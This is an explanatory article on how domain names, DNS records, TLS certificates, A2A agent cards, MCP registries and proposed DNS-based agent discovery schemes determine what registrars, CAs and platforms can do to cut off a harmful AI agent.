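# Domain names, certificates and blockchain names in AI agent discovery: what suspension, seizure and revocation can stop

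## How names and certificates work, and who controls them

An AI agent is a program built on an AI model that takes actions and calls other services with little step-by-step human direction. Many agents accept requests over the internet, and the programs that use them find them by web address, as a browser finds a website. Suppose one of these agents is doing harm, such as sending out false invoices, and its operator ignores every message or has given a false name. The agent's address contains a domain name, which depends on systems run by other organisations. Several of these organisations can withdraw their services without the operator's consent. Whether that stops the agent depends on what other programs need the name for.

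### From a name to a machine

Machines on the internet reach one another by IP address, a number that identifies a device on the network. The Domain Name System (DNS) supplies the IP address for a given name. *DNS Terminology* (Hoffman and Fujiwara, 2024), a glossary from the engineering body that standardises internet protocols, describes the DNS in part as a distributed database, and no single party holds all the entries. The database is divided into zones. In a step called delegation, the party that runs a zone can hand the names beneath it to someone else by adding a record that lists the other party's name servers, the machines that answer queries about those names.

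To reach an agent at the invented address agent.example.com, a client (any program that uses the agent) passes the name to a resolver, a server that looks up names for clients. Internet providers, employers and cloud companies run resolvers, and some companies offer public ones. If the resolver has no stored answer, it starts from the root, the zone above all others. Resolver software often includes a list of the root servers' addresses.

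The root zone holds the delegations of the top-level domains, such as .com and .jp. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a nonprofit, manages its content, and the American company Verisign checks ICANN's changes, carries them out and publishes the result, as Kane explains in *Verisign and ICANN Renew Root Zone Maintainer Service Agreement*. Verisign counts thirteen root server identities, lettered A to M, and twelve operators, and runs two of the letters itself. Root servers don't store the address of agent.example.com, so they answer a query for it with a referral, a reply that lists the servers to try next, in this case those of .com. The root is a poor place to act against one agent because the entry that ICANN could remove there covers a whole top-level domain.

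The operator of a top-level domain is called its registry, which for .com is again Verisign. Its servers return a referral to the name servers for example.com. Most of the power over a single domain comes from controlling the delegation record behind that referral. If the registry removes the record, its servers reply that the name does not exist. Customers usually register names through a registrar, which passes their instructions to the registry over a standard protocol. According to a legal briefing on domain security from Mondaq (2026), the registrar sells the name and keeps the customer's account, while a lock at the registry is designed to stay in place even if an intruder gets into that account. Either company can take a domain out of the DNS (a hold), and a court can order either to help transfer control of it (a seizure). ICANN's 2026 round will add more top-level domains and possibly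 more registries. ICANN has confirmed that 1,616 applications will proceed, some of which may compete for the same name.

The lookup ends at the DNS host, which runs the name servers that hold the address record for example.com. Hoffman and Fujiwara list three possible hosts: the domain's holder, the registrar acting for the holder, or a third company. The resolver passes the address to the client, which connects to the machine, and the DNS plays no further part in the exchange.

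Formally, whoever decides what data goes into a zone is the registry for that zone, as Hoffman and Fujiwara note. A hosting platform that gives each customer a name under its own domain therefore plays roughly the same role for those customers as Verisign does for holders of .com names. The platform can delete one agent's name and leave the rest alone. The registrar and the .com registry cannot remove just one agent's name, because they can change only the delegation of the platform's entire domain. Resolver operators can also withhold an answer from their own users, as some do for malware sites, but this does not affect anyone who uses a different resolver.

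Resolvers store the DNS records they retrieve. Every record has a time to live (TTL), the maximum number of seconds for which a resolver may reuse it before querying the source again. The TTL can range from 0 to 2³¹ − 1 seconds, or about 68 years. A resolver may discard a record sooner, and Hoffman and Fujiwara add that some servers ignore certain TTLs, such as very short ones, against the standard's advice.

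A withdrawn name therefore stops resolving gradually. Let D be the TTL of the delegation record and A the TTL of the address record, and suppose that the registry deletes the delegation just after a resolver has cached it. For the next D seconds the resolver continues to query the DNS host, whose servers still answer. If it fetches the address at the end of that period, it may reuse it for another A seconds, so its users can still find the agent up to D + A seconds after the deletion. If D is one day and A is one hour, for example, that makes 25 hours. If the DNS host deletes the address record instead, the name stops resolving within A, which is one hour in this example. The sum D + A is a simplification, because the DNS host keeps its own copy of the delegation record, with its own TTL, and some resolvers use that copy. Resolvers also temporarily cache the fact that a name does not exist,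 so a registrar that suspends the wrong agent's name cannot restore it for everyone at once.

### What a certificate proves

The DNS gives the client an address but no evidence that the machine there belongs to the holder of the name. Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind https addresses, encrypts the connection and lets the client check the server's claim to the name. The server presents a certificate, which the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* define as an electronic document that uses a digital signature to tie a public key to an identity. The server also uses the matching private key in the opening exchange, which someone who had only copied the certificate could not do. The client then checks that the certificate contains the name it asked for and has not expired, and that the signature traces back to an organisation it trusts, called a certificate authority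 (CA).

A CA can verify a company's name and include it in a certificate, but a domain-validated certificate shows only that the applicant controlled the domain name when the CA checked. It doesn't identify the applicant or show how the software at that address behaves, so a fraudulent agent can hold a valid certificate.

Before issuing a certificate, the CA must check that the applicant controls every name in it. According to *Challenge Types* from Let's Encrypt, a CA that issues certificates automatically, the most common test uses a file. The CA sends a token to the applicant's software, which places it in a file at a set path on the web server, and the CA then fetches the file through the domain name. Alternatively, the applicant puts a random value into one of the domain's DNS records. The CA/Browser Forum requires at least 112 bits of randomness in this value, far too many to guess.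 For both tests, the CA must also get the same result from several points on the network, so that an attacker can't pass by diverting traffic near one of them. Since 15 March 2026, the CA has also had to verify the cryptographic signatures on the domain's DNS data, if there are any.

Both tests run through the DNS, because the CA looks up the name like any other client. Whoever controls a domain's DNS can therefore often get certificates for it. Mondaq lists this among the dangers of weak domain security, but it applies equally to an authority that has lawfully taken over a domain. An operator who has lost the domain cannot pass a new test, but the effect can be delayed because a CA may currently rely on most completed tests for up to 200 days. That limit falls to 100 days on 15 March 2027 and to 10 days on 15 March 2029. On the same dates, the maximum life of a certificate falls from 200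 days to 100 and then to 47. Operators will therefore have to prove control of their names much more often. A CA can also cancel a certificate before it expires, which is called revocation.

A client's software determines which CAs it trusts. Browsers, operating systems and programming libraries come with a set of root certificates, each belonging to a CA. A root CA signs the certificates of subordinate CAs, which sign the certificates of individual servers. The client accepts a server's certificate if it can follow the signatures back to a root on its list. The CA/Browser Forum is a voluntary association of CAs and software suppliers, and its rules become mandatory for CAs only when the suppliers adopt and enforce them. Suppliers can sanction a CA by dropping its root, which makes the CA useless to everyone who uses their software.

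Agents seldom work through a browser, so their list of trusted CAs usually comes from a library or the operating system, and whoever runs the client can add to it. The CA/Browser Forum's rules do not cover companies that run a private CA for internal use. Public CAs matter most when the client and server have had no earlier dealings, since two operators who have exchanged private root certificates in advance don't need them.

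### Agents on the same machinery

Two widely used protocols for connecting agents run over the web, so they rely on domain names and certificates. Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that lets one agent find another and give it tasks. Google released it in April 2025, and version 1.0 became final on 12 March 2026 (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). An A2A agent normally publishes a description of itself, called an agent card, at a fixed path on its domain.

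The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent with tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now houses both protocols. Carey's *The next generation of MCP* describes how MCP began with servers on the user's own machine and later moved onto the web. A local server needs no domain name, and nothing a registrar or CA does will affect it. A remote MCP server is a web service at a URL, and the project designed the protocol's latest revision to run on ordinary web infrastructure (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

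### Four possible effects

A lever, in what follows, is an action by which a party other than the operator can stop a name, address or certificate from working. People who call for an agent to be "taken down" may have any of four results in mind:

1. New clients cannot find the agent. A program that has never used it looks up the name and receives no address.
2. Existing clients cannot connect. Programs that have used the agent before try to reach it again and fail.
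3. The agent can no longer prove its identity. It still answers at its address, but it has no certificate that clients accept for its name.
4. The program itself stops running.

A single measure may produce one of these results without the others. A hold on a domain stops new clients from finding the address once cached DNS answers expire, but clients that are already connected stay connected because they need no further lookup. Revoking a certificate doesn't change the DNS, so clients still find the address, but those that check for revocation then refuse to connect.

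Withdrawing a name or a certificate never stops the program by itself, because the records are kept elsewhere. The registry's servers hold the delegation record, the DNS host's servers hold the address record, and the CA's servers hold the notice of revocation. Clients and resolvers consult these records, but the machine that runs the agent does not need to. When a registry deletes a delegation, it sends nothing to that machine, so the program keeps running and anyone who has the IP address can still use it. After a revocation, the agent keeps its private key, but others may no longer accept the certificate.

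Unlike a website, which depends on visitors, an agent can keep working after its domain name stops working. It sends mail, queries databases and calls other services over connections that it opens itself, and those depend on the other services' names. A2A explicitly supports this kind of work. Ghumare describes how a client can give an agent a long task and register an address for notifications, so that the agent can report back without the client keeping a connection open. An agent that accepted such a task an hour before its domain stopped working could still finish it and report back.

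Losing the domain may still disrupt the program indirectly. Mondaq points out that a company's main domain also carries its email, employee logins and password-reset messages. An agent whose accounts elsewhere depend on an email address at that domain may lose those accounts, and one that fetches its instructions from a server under the domain may run out of tasks. The extent of the disruption depends on the operator's setup, which outsiders usually cannot see. To end the process itself, someone has to act on the machine, ordinarily the operator or the hosting company.

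## How A2A agents and remote MCP servers are found

How much an agent loses when it loses its domain depends on how many of the steps in finding it, checking it and logging in to it need that domain. In a hypothetical example, an operator has registered example.com and runs a translation agent at translate.example.com. The agent accepts tasks over A2A and offers the same translations as a tool over MCP. The address record for translate.example.com has a TTL of 300 seconds, and clients may cache the agent card for an hour.

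### From a domain name to an A2A connection

The A2A Protocol's *Agent Discovery in A2A* describes three ways a client can get the translation agent's card. If the client knows the agent's domain, it can request the card at a fixed path, here https://translate.example.com/.well-known/agent-card.json. It can also query an agent registry, a directory that returns cards or links to them for a given skill. Finally, someone may have already put the card or its address in the client's settings.

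According to Ghumare, every tool tries the fixed path first. Older guides call the file at that path agent.json, a name the A2A Protocol project changed in July 2025. In a June 2025 version of the discovery page, the project wrote that the fixed path reduces the problem to ["find the agent's domain"].

If translate.example.com does not resolve, a client that starts from the domain can't get the card, but one that starts from an agent registry might, because the registry may hold its own copy. A2A doesn't standardise how agent registries work, so how long that copy stays available depends on whoever runs the registry. The operator can also delist the translation agent without any change to example.com. Most agent registries are ordinary web services with their own domains, though ERC-8004 puts one in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain.

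The card is a JSON file with a name, a description, a list of skills and a field called supportedInterfaces. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines this field as an ordered list of the places where the agent accepts requests. Each entry has a url, a protocolBinding (the message format) and a protocolVersion. The client sends its request to the URL in the first entry whose format it supports.

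In production, an endpoint's URL must be a full https address, but the definition of the field does not require it to be on the card's own domain. A card at one domain can list an endpoint at another, or at a bare IP address. The specification's sample card keeps everything on one host, and so does the translation agent, whose only A2A endpoint is https://translate.example.com/a2a/v1. Anyone checking whether a domain hold will cut an agent off has to read the whole list of endpoints in its card, because the specification advises clients to fall back on the agent's other protocols.

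The client then resolves the name in the URL and opens a TLS connection. Encryption is mandatory in production, but checking the server's certificate against trusted CAs is only a "SHOULD", which in internet standards means a recommendation that implementers may set aside with good reason. A client that skips the check will connect even to an agent without a valid certificate, so a CA's power over an A2A agent depends partly on whether client developers implement the check.

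Many agents also require a login. The card's securitySchemes field gives the login method and often a related address. In the specification's sample card, that address belongs to Google's login service. The translation agent uses a login company at login.example.net, so its customers depend on a domain its operator does not own.

The A2A specification advises servers to state how long clients may cache a card. When that time is up, the client asks the server whether the card has changed. The specification also advises clients to follow the HTTP caching standard, which lets a client keep using an expired copy if it cannot reach the server, unless the server has forbidden this. A client can therefore keep using a card for longer than the stated time after the card's domain stops working.

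This makes little difference for the translation agent. If its DNS host deletes the address record, resolvers that respect the TTL drop the address within 300 seconds. A client whose card is good for another 55 minutes then cannot resolve the URL in it. The card's lifetime matters when the endpoint is on a different domain from the card. A client could then fetch the card at the end of the 300 seconds and use it for another 3,600, so it might not have to look for the card again until 3,900 seconds, or 65 minutes, after the deletion.

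### What a card signature needs from the domain

Anyone who can alter a card can send the agent's clients somewhere else. Ghumare mentions an attack called shadowing, in which a copy of a trusted card differs only in its endpoint URL. TLS protects a card in transit from the agent's server, but not in a registry's database or a client's cache. A2A therefore lets operators sign their cards.

To produce a signature, the operator's software removes the signatures field and certain default values, then puts the remaining JSON into a canonical form, in which the same content always gives the same bytes. It signs the result together with a short header. If *h* is the encoded header, *c* the encoded canonical card, *s* the signature and *k* the operator's public key, the client computes

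Verify(*k*, *h* . *c*, *s*)

where the dot is a literal full stop between the two strings. The answer is yes or no. Nothing in the calculation involves the DNS, so the signature still verifies after the domain has gone, provided that the client has the key.

Clients may need the domain to get the key. The header must contain a key identifier, kid, and may contain a jku field, a URL from which clients can download the operator's public keys. Under the A2A Protocol specification, clients retrieve the key using these two fields or take it from their own trusted store. In Ghumare's sample code, the jku URL is on the agent's own host. The translation agent's jku URL is also on its own host, at https://translate.example.com/jwks.json.

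After a hold on example.com, a client that stored the key earlier can still verify the card, but one that has to download the key gets no answer. AG2, an open-source framework for building agents, treats a failed key download as a failed verification, so the connection fails, according to AG2's *Card Signing*. If the jku address were on another domain, the hold would not affect verification.

A valid signature on an Agent Card doesn't help a client connect to a URL that no longer resolves. It is useful when the endpoint is at a different address, or when the client got the card from a registry and wants to check that it is genuine. AG2 points out that, unlike the protection of a TLS connection, the signature stays with the card when it is cached or passed through a registry.

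Unlike a hold, a seizure lets whoever receives example.com put new keys at the jku address and sign a new card with them. Clients that download the key from that address will accept the new card, while clients that rely on the old stored key will reject it. Ghumare warns that a signature protects the card's content but leaves the client to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key. Both an authority that lawfully takes over the domain and a thief who steals it can take advantage of this.

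The specification forbids clients to use expired or revoked keys, but a client that stores a key and never returns to the jku address may not learn that the operator has withdrawn it. Once the domain is on hold, the client cannot find out from that address.

It is hard to judge how often any of this matters, because signing cards is optional and clients are only advised to verify signatures. In AG2, a developer has to turn verification on. The client then also rejects unsigned cards, because an attacker could otherwise bypass the check by deleting the signature.

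### Remote MCP servers and their logins

An MCP client usually starts from a URL that a person copied from the provider's website or picked from a list in an application. For the translation agent, the URL is https://translate.example.com/mcp. If the server requires no login, the client resolves the domain name, connects and begins work.

Logins are optional in MCP, as the Model Context Protocol project states. A server that has one relies on further files at https addresses. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Server Discovery* (2026), part of the specification of 28 July 2026, sets out the sequence:

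1. The client sends a request without an access token, and the server refuses it. The refusal may include the address of a metadata file.
2. The client downloads that file. If the refusal contained no address, the client tries fixed paths on the server's domain, here starting with /.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp.
3. The file lists at least one authorization server, the service that handles logins and issues tokens. The client chooses one and downloads a second metadata file from a fixed path on that server's domain.
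4. The client checks that the issuer value in the second file is identical to the identifier from which it built the address. If the two differ, it must not use the file.
5. The client goes through the login, receives a token and repeats its original request with the token attached.

A new customer of the translation agent therefore needs two working domains: example.com for the server and its metadata, and login.example.net for the login. A hold on login.example.net would lock out the agent's new customers, but also those of every other service that uses the login company. The login company can target this one server by refusing to issue tokens for it. Existing customers could keep using the agent until their tokens expired, as long as the agent can check tokens without contacting the login company.

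When a login moves to a new domain, clients must register again with the new authorization server and must not reuse their old credentials. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project clarified this in the July revision. A metadata file can list several authorization servers, so losing one need not stop all logins, but a client must register separately with each. Some clients also store the login details in their settings and can continue without the metadata files.

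### Namespaces in the official MCP registry

The MCP project runs a public MCP registry, which it still labels a preview. Every entry's name begins with a namespace, and publishers must prove their right to that namespace before adding an entry. Someone who logs in through the code-hosting site GitHub gets io.github followed by their username. The holder of example.com can use com.example, the domain in reverse, so the translation agent's MCP server appears as com.example/translate.

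The Model Context Protocol project's instructions describe two ways to prove control of a domain such as example.com. In both, the publisher creates a key pair and publishes the public key, either in a DNS TXT record (which holds free text) on example.com itself or in a file at https://example.com/.well-known/mcp-registry-auth. When the publisher logs in, the publishing tool signs a timestamp with the private key, and the MCP registry fetches the public key and checks the signature. The registry does not follow redirects when it fetches the file, so a publisher cannot keep the file on another host and redirect the request there.

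Neither proof works while example.com is on hold, so the operator cannot log in again to publish or update entries. The existing entry probably stays until somebody removes it, even if the domain is gone, because the instructions describe the test as part of logging in and mention no later check. CAs limit a similar problem by giving certificates an end date, but the instructions mention none for registry entries.

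After a hold, a leftover entry does little harm, because clients cannot resolve its address. The danger is greater when someone else takes over the domain, through a seizure or by buying it after the operator let it expire. The new holder can publish a new key, log in and use the com.example namespace. The old entry also sends clients to whatever machine the new holder chooses, and a client that chose the server from the MCP registry may have no reason to notice.

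A publisher's right to use a GitHub namespace depends on an account that GitHub can close and a registrar has no influence over. The MCP registry lets only an organisation's owners on GitHub publish under its namespace, so that ordinary members cannot overwrite its entries.

### Server Cards

A proposal, SEP-2127, would give MCP a counterpart to the agent card, a description of a server that a client could read before connecting. Accounts of where the file belongs have differed. Lumar's *MCP server card*, a page from a company that sells website-auditing tools, reported on 26 August 2026 that the draft placed the card at the server's own URL followed by /server-card and ruled out the /.well-known/ path. On 7 September, MCP Playground, another vendor, reported that the file was at /.well-known/mcp/server-cards.json.

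Lumar now reports that the format became final on 6 October 2026. It says the final text reserves the /server-card address but permits others, and that the drafters considered a /.well-known/ location without recommending it. The date comes from this one vendor's page, and the charter of the Model Context Protocol working group lists the proposal as a draft with a target date of 3 April 2026. The format is therefore probably final, but this remains unconfirmed until the project's own documents agree.

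All of these locations are https addresses, so a client normally needs the domain to reach any of them. The choice of location does matter when several servers share a host, because the host operator controls the /.well-known/ directory, while the operator of a single server may control only the paths under that server's URL. The server operator could publish a card at the /server-card address without the host operator's help, but the host operator could still remove it.

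### Agents on a platform's domain

Many operators use a name from their hosting platform instead of registering a domain for an agent. Cloudflare offers names under workers.dev, and Google Cloud Run offers them under run.app. As with any hosted name, the platform can remove a single agent, but a registrar cannot. A CA likewise cannot revoke a certificate for one agent alone if the platform covers all its customers' names with a single wildcard certificate.

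A2A also lets many agents share one endpoint. An entry in supportedInterfaces may include a tenant value, a string that clients must send back with every request. These agents have the same hostname and certificate. Nobody outside the platform can withdraw one of them by name, because it doesn't have its own DNS name. The platform can stop sending requests to that tenant and leave the rest running.

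The share of listed agents that use platform names is uncertain, and it affects where a complaint should go. If most of them used names from a handful of platforms, complaints to registrars would have little effect, and a few companies would decide most cases under their terms of service. The official MCP registry publishes the URLs of remote servers, so researchers can count the hostnames, but they would have to interpret the result with some caution. The io.github prefix records how a publisher logged in, and a server with that prefix may well run on its owner's domain. An operator can also point a private domain at a platform's machines, in which case both the registrar and the platform can cut the agent off. The count also wouldn't measure use, so a hundred abandoned experiments on free platform names would outweigh one busy server.

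### Agents with no name to withdraw

Registrars and CAs have no power over a local MCP server, which the client starts as a program on the same machine and communicates with through the program's input and output. The server takes any credentials from the machine's settings, so the login sequence above does not apply. The nearest equivalent to a hold is for the package index that distributes the program to remove it, which stops new installations but leaves existing copies in place.

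Agents on a private network may not need a public name either. *A2A DNS-SD* (2026), an IETF internet draft from August, proposes that A2A agents on the same machine or local network find each other through DNS queries that stay on that network. No registrar would control those names.

An agent that only makes outgoing calls can also do without a name, because nobody needs to find it or connect to it. Such an agent might run every hour, read a mailbox and post messages on other people's websites. A registrar that receives a complaint about it may have no domain to suspend, but the services it uses can stop it by closing its account, cancelling its access key or blocking its IP address.

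Some newer identification schemes do give outgoing agents a domain. The July revision of MCP recommends Client ID Metadata Documents, where a client uses an https URL as its identifier and publishes its details at that address (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An authorization server has to look up the client's domain to fetch those details. If the domain is on hold and the server has no stored copy, the client may be unable to log in there. This applies only where both use the scheme, since MCP still permits other kinds of registration.

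Web Bot Auth does something similar for ordinary web traffic. Websites have long tried to recognise automated visitors by the name in their request headers, which anyone can copy, or by IP address, which unrelated programs may share. In 2025, Cloudflare engineers proposed a scheme based on signatures to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. The operator of a bot or agent creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one in a file at a fixed path on a domain. The agent signs each request. The signature covers the host being visited and carries an expiry time, so a site that receives it cannot usefully replay it elsewhere. The request can also include a Signature-Agent header that gives the location of the key file. The website downloads the key and checks the signature.

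A hold on that domain prevents websites from downloading the key, although sites that have stored it can still verify requests. A seizure lets the new holder remove or replace the key. In both cases the agent can still send requests, and each website decides how to treat visitors it can't identify. The scheme is voluntary, so an operator who expects complaints can leave the signature out. Withdrawing the domain would therefore hurt an agent mainly on sites that turn away unsigned visitors.

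### Every name the translation agent needs

Suppose the translation agent also signs its outgoing requests with Web Bot Auth and calls a language model that another company hosts. It then depends on names at the following points.

| Step | Name | Effect if the name stops resolving |
|---|---|---|
| Clients fetch the agent card | translate.example.com | New clients that start from the domain get no card |
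| Clients connect to the A2A or MCP endpoint | translate.example.com | New connections fail once cached addresses expire |
| MCP clients fetch the server's login metadata | translate.example.com | New clients cannot find the login service unless they have its details |
| Clients download the card-signing key | translate.example.com | Clients without a stored key cannot verify the card |
| A CA checks control of the name | translate.example.com | The operator cannot pass a new check for a certificate |
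| The MCP registry checks the namespace | example.com | The operator cannot log in to publish or update the entry |
| Websites download the Web Bot Auth key | example.com | Sites without a stored key cannot verify the agent's requests |
| Customers log in | login.example.net | New customers cannot get a token |
| Clients search an agent registry or the MCP registry | The directory's own domain | Clients cannot find the agent by searching there |
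| The agent reports a finished task | The client's domain | That client receives no notification |
| The agent calls its language model | The model company's domain | The agent cannot translate |

A hold on example.com affects the first seven rows, because translate.example.com is a subdomain of it. The hold does not affect the last four, so the agent can still finish the tasks it has accepted.

The steps fail at different times. New connections fail within about five minutes if the DNS host deletes the address record. A deletion at the .com registry can take longer to have an effect, by as much as the delegation's TTL, which the agent's operator does not set. The entry in the MCP registry may outlast both the certificate and the name.

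## Proposals to publish agents in the DNS itself

The DNS gives clients the translation agent's address, but its skills, login method and signing key are in files on web servers. Several groups of engineers want operators to put some of this information into DNS records, so that clients can also look up the agent's protocol and perhaps the key the agent should hold. Their proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that lapse after six months unless someone renews them, and none is a standard. If client developers adopted them, whoever controls a domain would also control more of what clients know about its agents.

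### A lookup under DNS-AID

DNS for AI Discovery (DNS-AID) uses an existing record type called SVCB, short for service binding, which tells a client which host provides a service and how to connect to it. Mozley, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *DNS for AI Discovery*, give an example record. Shortened, and with the translation agent's name put in, it looks like this:

```
translate.example.com. 3600 IN SVCB 1 . (
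    alpn="a2a" port=443
    ipv4hint=192.0.2.1
    well-known=agent-card.json )
```

- **translate.example.com.** is the name that the client looks up.
- **3600** is the TTL in seconds.
- **IN SVCB** gives the class (internet) and the record type.
- **1** is the priority. If there are several records, the client tries the lowest number first.
- **The single dot** means that the service is at the same name. An operator whose agent runs on a platform would put the platform's hostname here.
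- **alpn** gives the protocol, here A2A. An agent that also offers MCP needs a second record.
- **port** is the port number, and 443 is the usual one for https.
- **ipv4hint** is an IP address that can save the client another lookup.
- **well-known** gives the file to fetch from the /.well-known/ directory, here the agent card.

If a DNS host tries to withdraw the agent's name by deleting its address record but overlooks the SVCB record, the hint in that record still contains the address, and some clients may use it to connect.

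An optional field, cap-sha256, contains a hash (a short fingerprint) of the file that describes the agent's abilities. Clients must refuse a file that does not match the hash. If the hash is of the agent card, clients would detect a copy that someone had altered in an agent registry or a cache.

Mozley and colleagues distinguish three cases by what the client already knows:

1. The client knows the agent's name. It makes one SVCB query and gets the record above.
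2. The client knows the organisation but not the agent. It queries _index._agents.example.com, and the answer points to a server with a list of the organisation's agents. The client picks one, remembers it and continues as in the first case.
3. The client knows only that it needs, say, a translator. It has to use an outside search service.

DNS-AID covers the first two cases but does not specify the format of the organisation's list. A search service built on DNS-AID could cover the third by collecting many organisations' lists.

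The February version of the IETF's *DNS-AID* (2026) put agents under the _agents label, with names such as chat._agents.example.com. Since May, an agent's main record has been at an ordinary name, and operators can add an alias under _agents if they want one. Only the index has a fixed place under that label.

A hold on example.com would remove the index and all the agents' records at once, whereas the DNS host could delete a single record. If the index is on another company's server, that company can also delist an agent, but clients that already have the agent's name don't need the index.

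In *DNS-Based AI Discovery* (2026), slides for an IETF meeting, Sarikaya and Mozley present the DNS as a way to avoid proprietary registries that lock in their users. An operator can change registrar or DNS host and keep the same name, but the registry is harder to leave because a .com name cannot move to another top-level domain.

### Three other designs

*Agent Identity and Discovery (AID)* (Nemethi, 2026) is the simplest of the alternatives. It proposes a single TXT record at a fixed name, which for the translation agent would be _agent.translate.example.com. The record contains the endpoint's address, its protocol and a hint about how to log in. The endpoint can also sign a message to prove it holds a particular key.

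Agent Name Service v2 (ANS) ties an agent's identity to a domain name but adds its own agent registry and certificates. *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents* (Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues, 2026) describes a lookup that starts with the domain, continues with several other DNS records and ends at the ANS agent registry. If the registry removed an agent, clients that require ANS verification could reject that agent even though its domain still resolved.

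The same four engineers, all at Verisign, make their own proposal in *DNS-Based Agent Naming (DAN)* (Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues, 2026). It would create two record types. An AIDISCA record would combine an agent's protocol, abilities, endpoint and certificate fingerprint, so that a client could not receive only some of them. An AIINDEX record would list the domain's agents in the DNS itself, without the separate server that DNS-AID needs.

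| Proposal | What the operator publishes in the DNS | Other parties that could withhold something | Latest known version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS-AID | An SVCB record for each agent and a pointer to an index | The host of the index, for clients that start there | 02, of 27 May 2026, valid until 28 November 2026 |
| ANS v2 | Several records under the agent's domain | The ANS agent registry and the issuer of its certificates | 01, of April 2026, valid for six months at most |
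| AID | One TXT record at _agent | None for the lookup | 00, of 2 September 2026, valid until 6 March 2027 |
| DAN | An AIDISCA record for each agent and an AIINDEX record for the domain | None for the lookup | 00, of 5 June 2026, valid until 7 December 2026 |

In all four designs, as with agent cards, the endpoint can be on a different domain from the record that describes it.

### When the DNS vouches for keys

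Ordinary DNS answers carry no proof of origin, so an attacker on the network may be able to forge them. DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC) let the operator of a zone sign its records. The parent zone then publishes and signs a hash of the operator's public key. To check a record for translate.example.com, a resolver starts with the root's public key, which it already has, and uses it to verify the key for .com. It then uses the .com key to verify the key for example.com, and that key to verify the record. The hash of example.com's key is in the .com zone, which Verisign controls.

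DNS-based Authentication of Named Entities (DANE) extends this chain to the server. The operator publishes a hash of the server's certificate or public key, usually in a TLSA record, and the client compares it with the certificate the server presents. A number in the record determines whether this check adds to the usual CA check or replaces it. DAN adopts DANE's rules, and its example record uses the number 3, which means no CA is involved and the operator can issue its own certificate.

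A CA has nothing to revoke in that case, but the registry has more power. If the translation agent has an ordinary certificate and Verisign puts example.com on hold, a client that has kept the IP address can still connect and verify the certificate for translate.example.com until it expires. If the agent relies on DANE alone, the client needs the DNS record to verify the key and cannot get a new copy during the hold. The hold then stops clients from verifying the agent as well as from looking up its address. A client that saved the signed records could use them until the signatures expire, but only Verisign can renew the signature on the hash in the .com zone.

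DNSSEC also allows Verisign to take a narrower measure, deleting the hash of example.com's key but leaving the delegation in place. The name would still resolve and ordinary clients would work as before, but a client that follows DAN would have to reject the agent's record because it could no longer validate it. After a seizure, the new holder could have the registry publish the hash of a different key, and every client that relies on DANE would accept the replacement server as genuine.

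How far this applies to DNS-AID depends on whether it requires DNSSEC. Seethiraju and colleagues write that it does, but in the May draft signing is only recommended and TLSA records are optional. Operators must sign only if they publish TLSA records. Mozley and colleagues accept that without DNSSEC a client has no guarantee that the records are authentic.

Mozley and colleagues also describe three ways for a client to treat TLSA records. By default, the client uses the record if there is one and otherwise falls back on the ordinary CA check. A second setting does the same but logs the missing record. A strict client refuses to connect without a matching record, which they consider unsuitable as a default because too few domains use DANE. CAs would therefore keep much of their present power with most DNS-AID clients. Seethiraju and colleagues are stricter in DAN, which requires clients to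 discard any record that fails DNSSEC validation.

Like a CA's certificate, a valid DNSSEC signature is no evidence that the agent is honest.

### Whether the data fits

Putting more data into the DNS makes its answers larger. These answers normally travel over UDP, a protocol that sends each message without first setting up a connection. Operators aim to keep answers below 1,232 bytes because a larger one may be split into fragments or make the client ask again over TCP, which is slower and sometimes fails.

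Seethiraju and colleagues estimated whether an agent's data would fit within this limit. They had little data on live agents, so they used substitutes. For endpoints they took 119,757 distinct web addresses from a public catalogue of programming interfaces, and for abilities they searched the source code of 62,739 listed MCP servers for the names of tools. They then added up the parts of a DNS message:

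| Part of the message | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Endpoint address (90 per cent were this short or shorter) | 108 |
| Names of the agent's tools (19 tools of 26 characters each) | 494 |
| Protocol identifier | 7 |
| DNSSEC signature, using a bulky older method | 296 |
| Certificate fingerprint | 35 |
| Message header, names and fixed fields | 86 |
| **Total** | **1,026** |

The total is about 83 per cent of the limit. This is a cautious estimate for a typical agent, since 90 per cent of the servers with detectable tools needed no more than 323 characters for the tool names, and a newer signature method would save 192 bytes. However, only 13,607 of the MCP servers, or 21.7 per cent, had detectable tools. The largest 1 per cent of those needed at least 1,918 characters for the tool names alone, so their records would exceed the limit.

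Agents that use two protocols could also exceed the size limit. The translation agent offers both A2A and MCP, so under DAN it would have two AIDISCA records at one name, and a DNS server returns both together. On the study's cautious figures, that answer would take about 1,670 bytes. With the newer signature and 323 characters of tool names in each record, it would take about 1,136 bytes and fit. An operator could also shorten the list of tools or put the records at separate names, so size is probably not a serious obstacle.

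The study didn't measure whether anyone publishes agents this way or how fast lookups would be in practice. Its authors work for Verisign, which would gain if agents needed domain names. Their arithmetic is easy to check, but whether a client needs only this short list of data is a matter of judgement. A client of the translation agent, for example, would still have to learn how to log in.

### The objection that the DNS is too slow

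Project NANDA, a research project that began at MIT, argues that the DNS is a poor basis for finding agents. In papers from 2025, Ramesh Raskar and his colleagues say that DNS updates and certificate revocation are too slow for agents that may appear, move and vanish within seconds. They propose an index with a short signed entry for each agent. The entry points to a separate signed document that gives the agent's current endpoints and credentials, so an operator can move the agent by changing only that document.

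Proponents of using the DNS reply that operators choose their own TTLs. Seethiraju and colleagues attribute stale data to these settings and to operating practice rather than to the DNS itself. DAN's example record has a TTL of 60 seconds, so resolvers that follow it would pick up a new endpoint within a minute. The operator can also replace the key's fingerprint in the same record without waiting for a CA to revoke a certificate.

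This works well for an agent that runs for days at a stable address, but less well for one that exists for ten seconds, because a minute is too long and some resolvers ignore very short TTLs. DNSSEC adds another delay, because an attacker who has recorded an old signed answer can replay it until the signature expires. Short-lived agents may not need public records, though, since an operator can publish one permanent endpoint and forward requests from there to whichever agents are running, much as A2A's tenant value allows.

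Neither side has settled the matter with measurements. Seethiraju and colleagues leave a comparison with NANDA to future work, and their study covers only message size.

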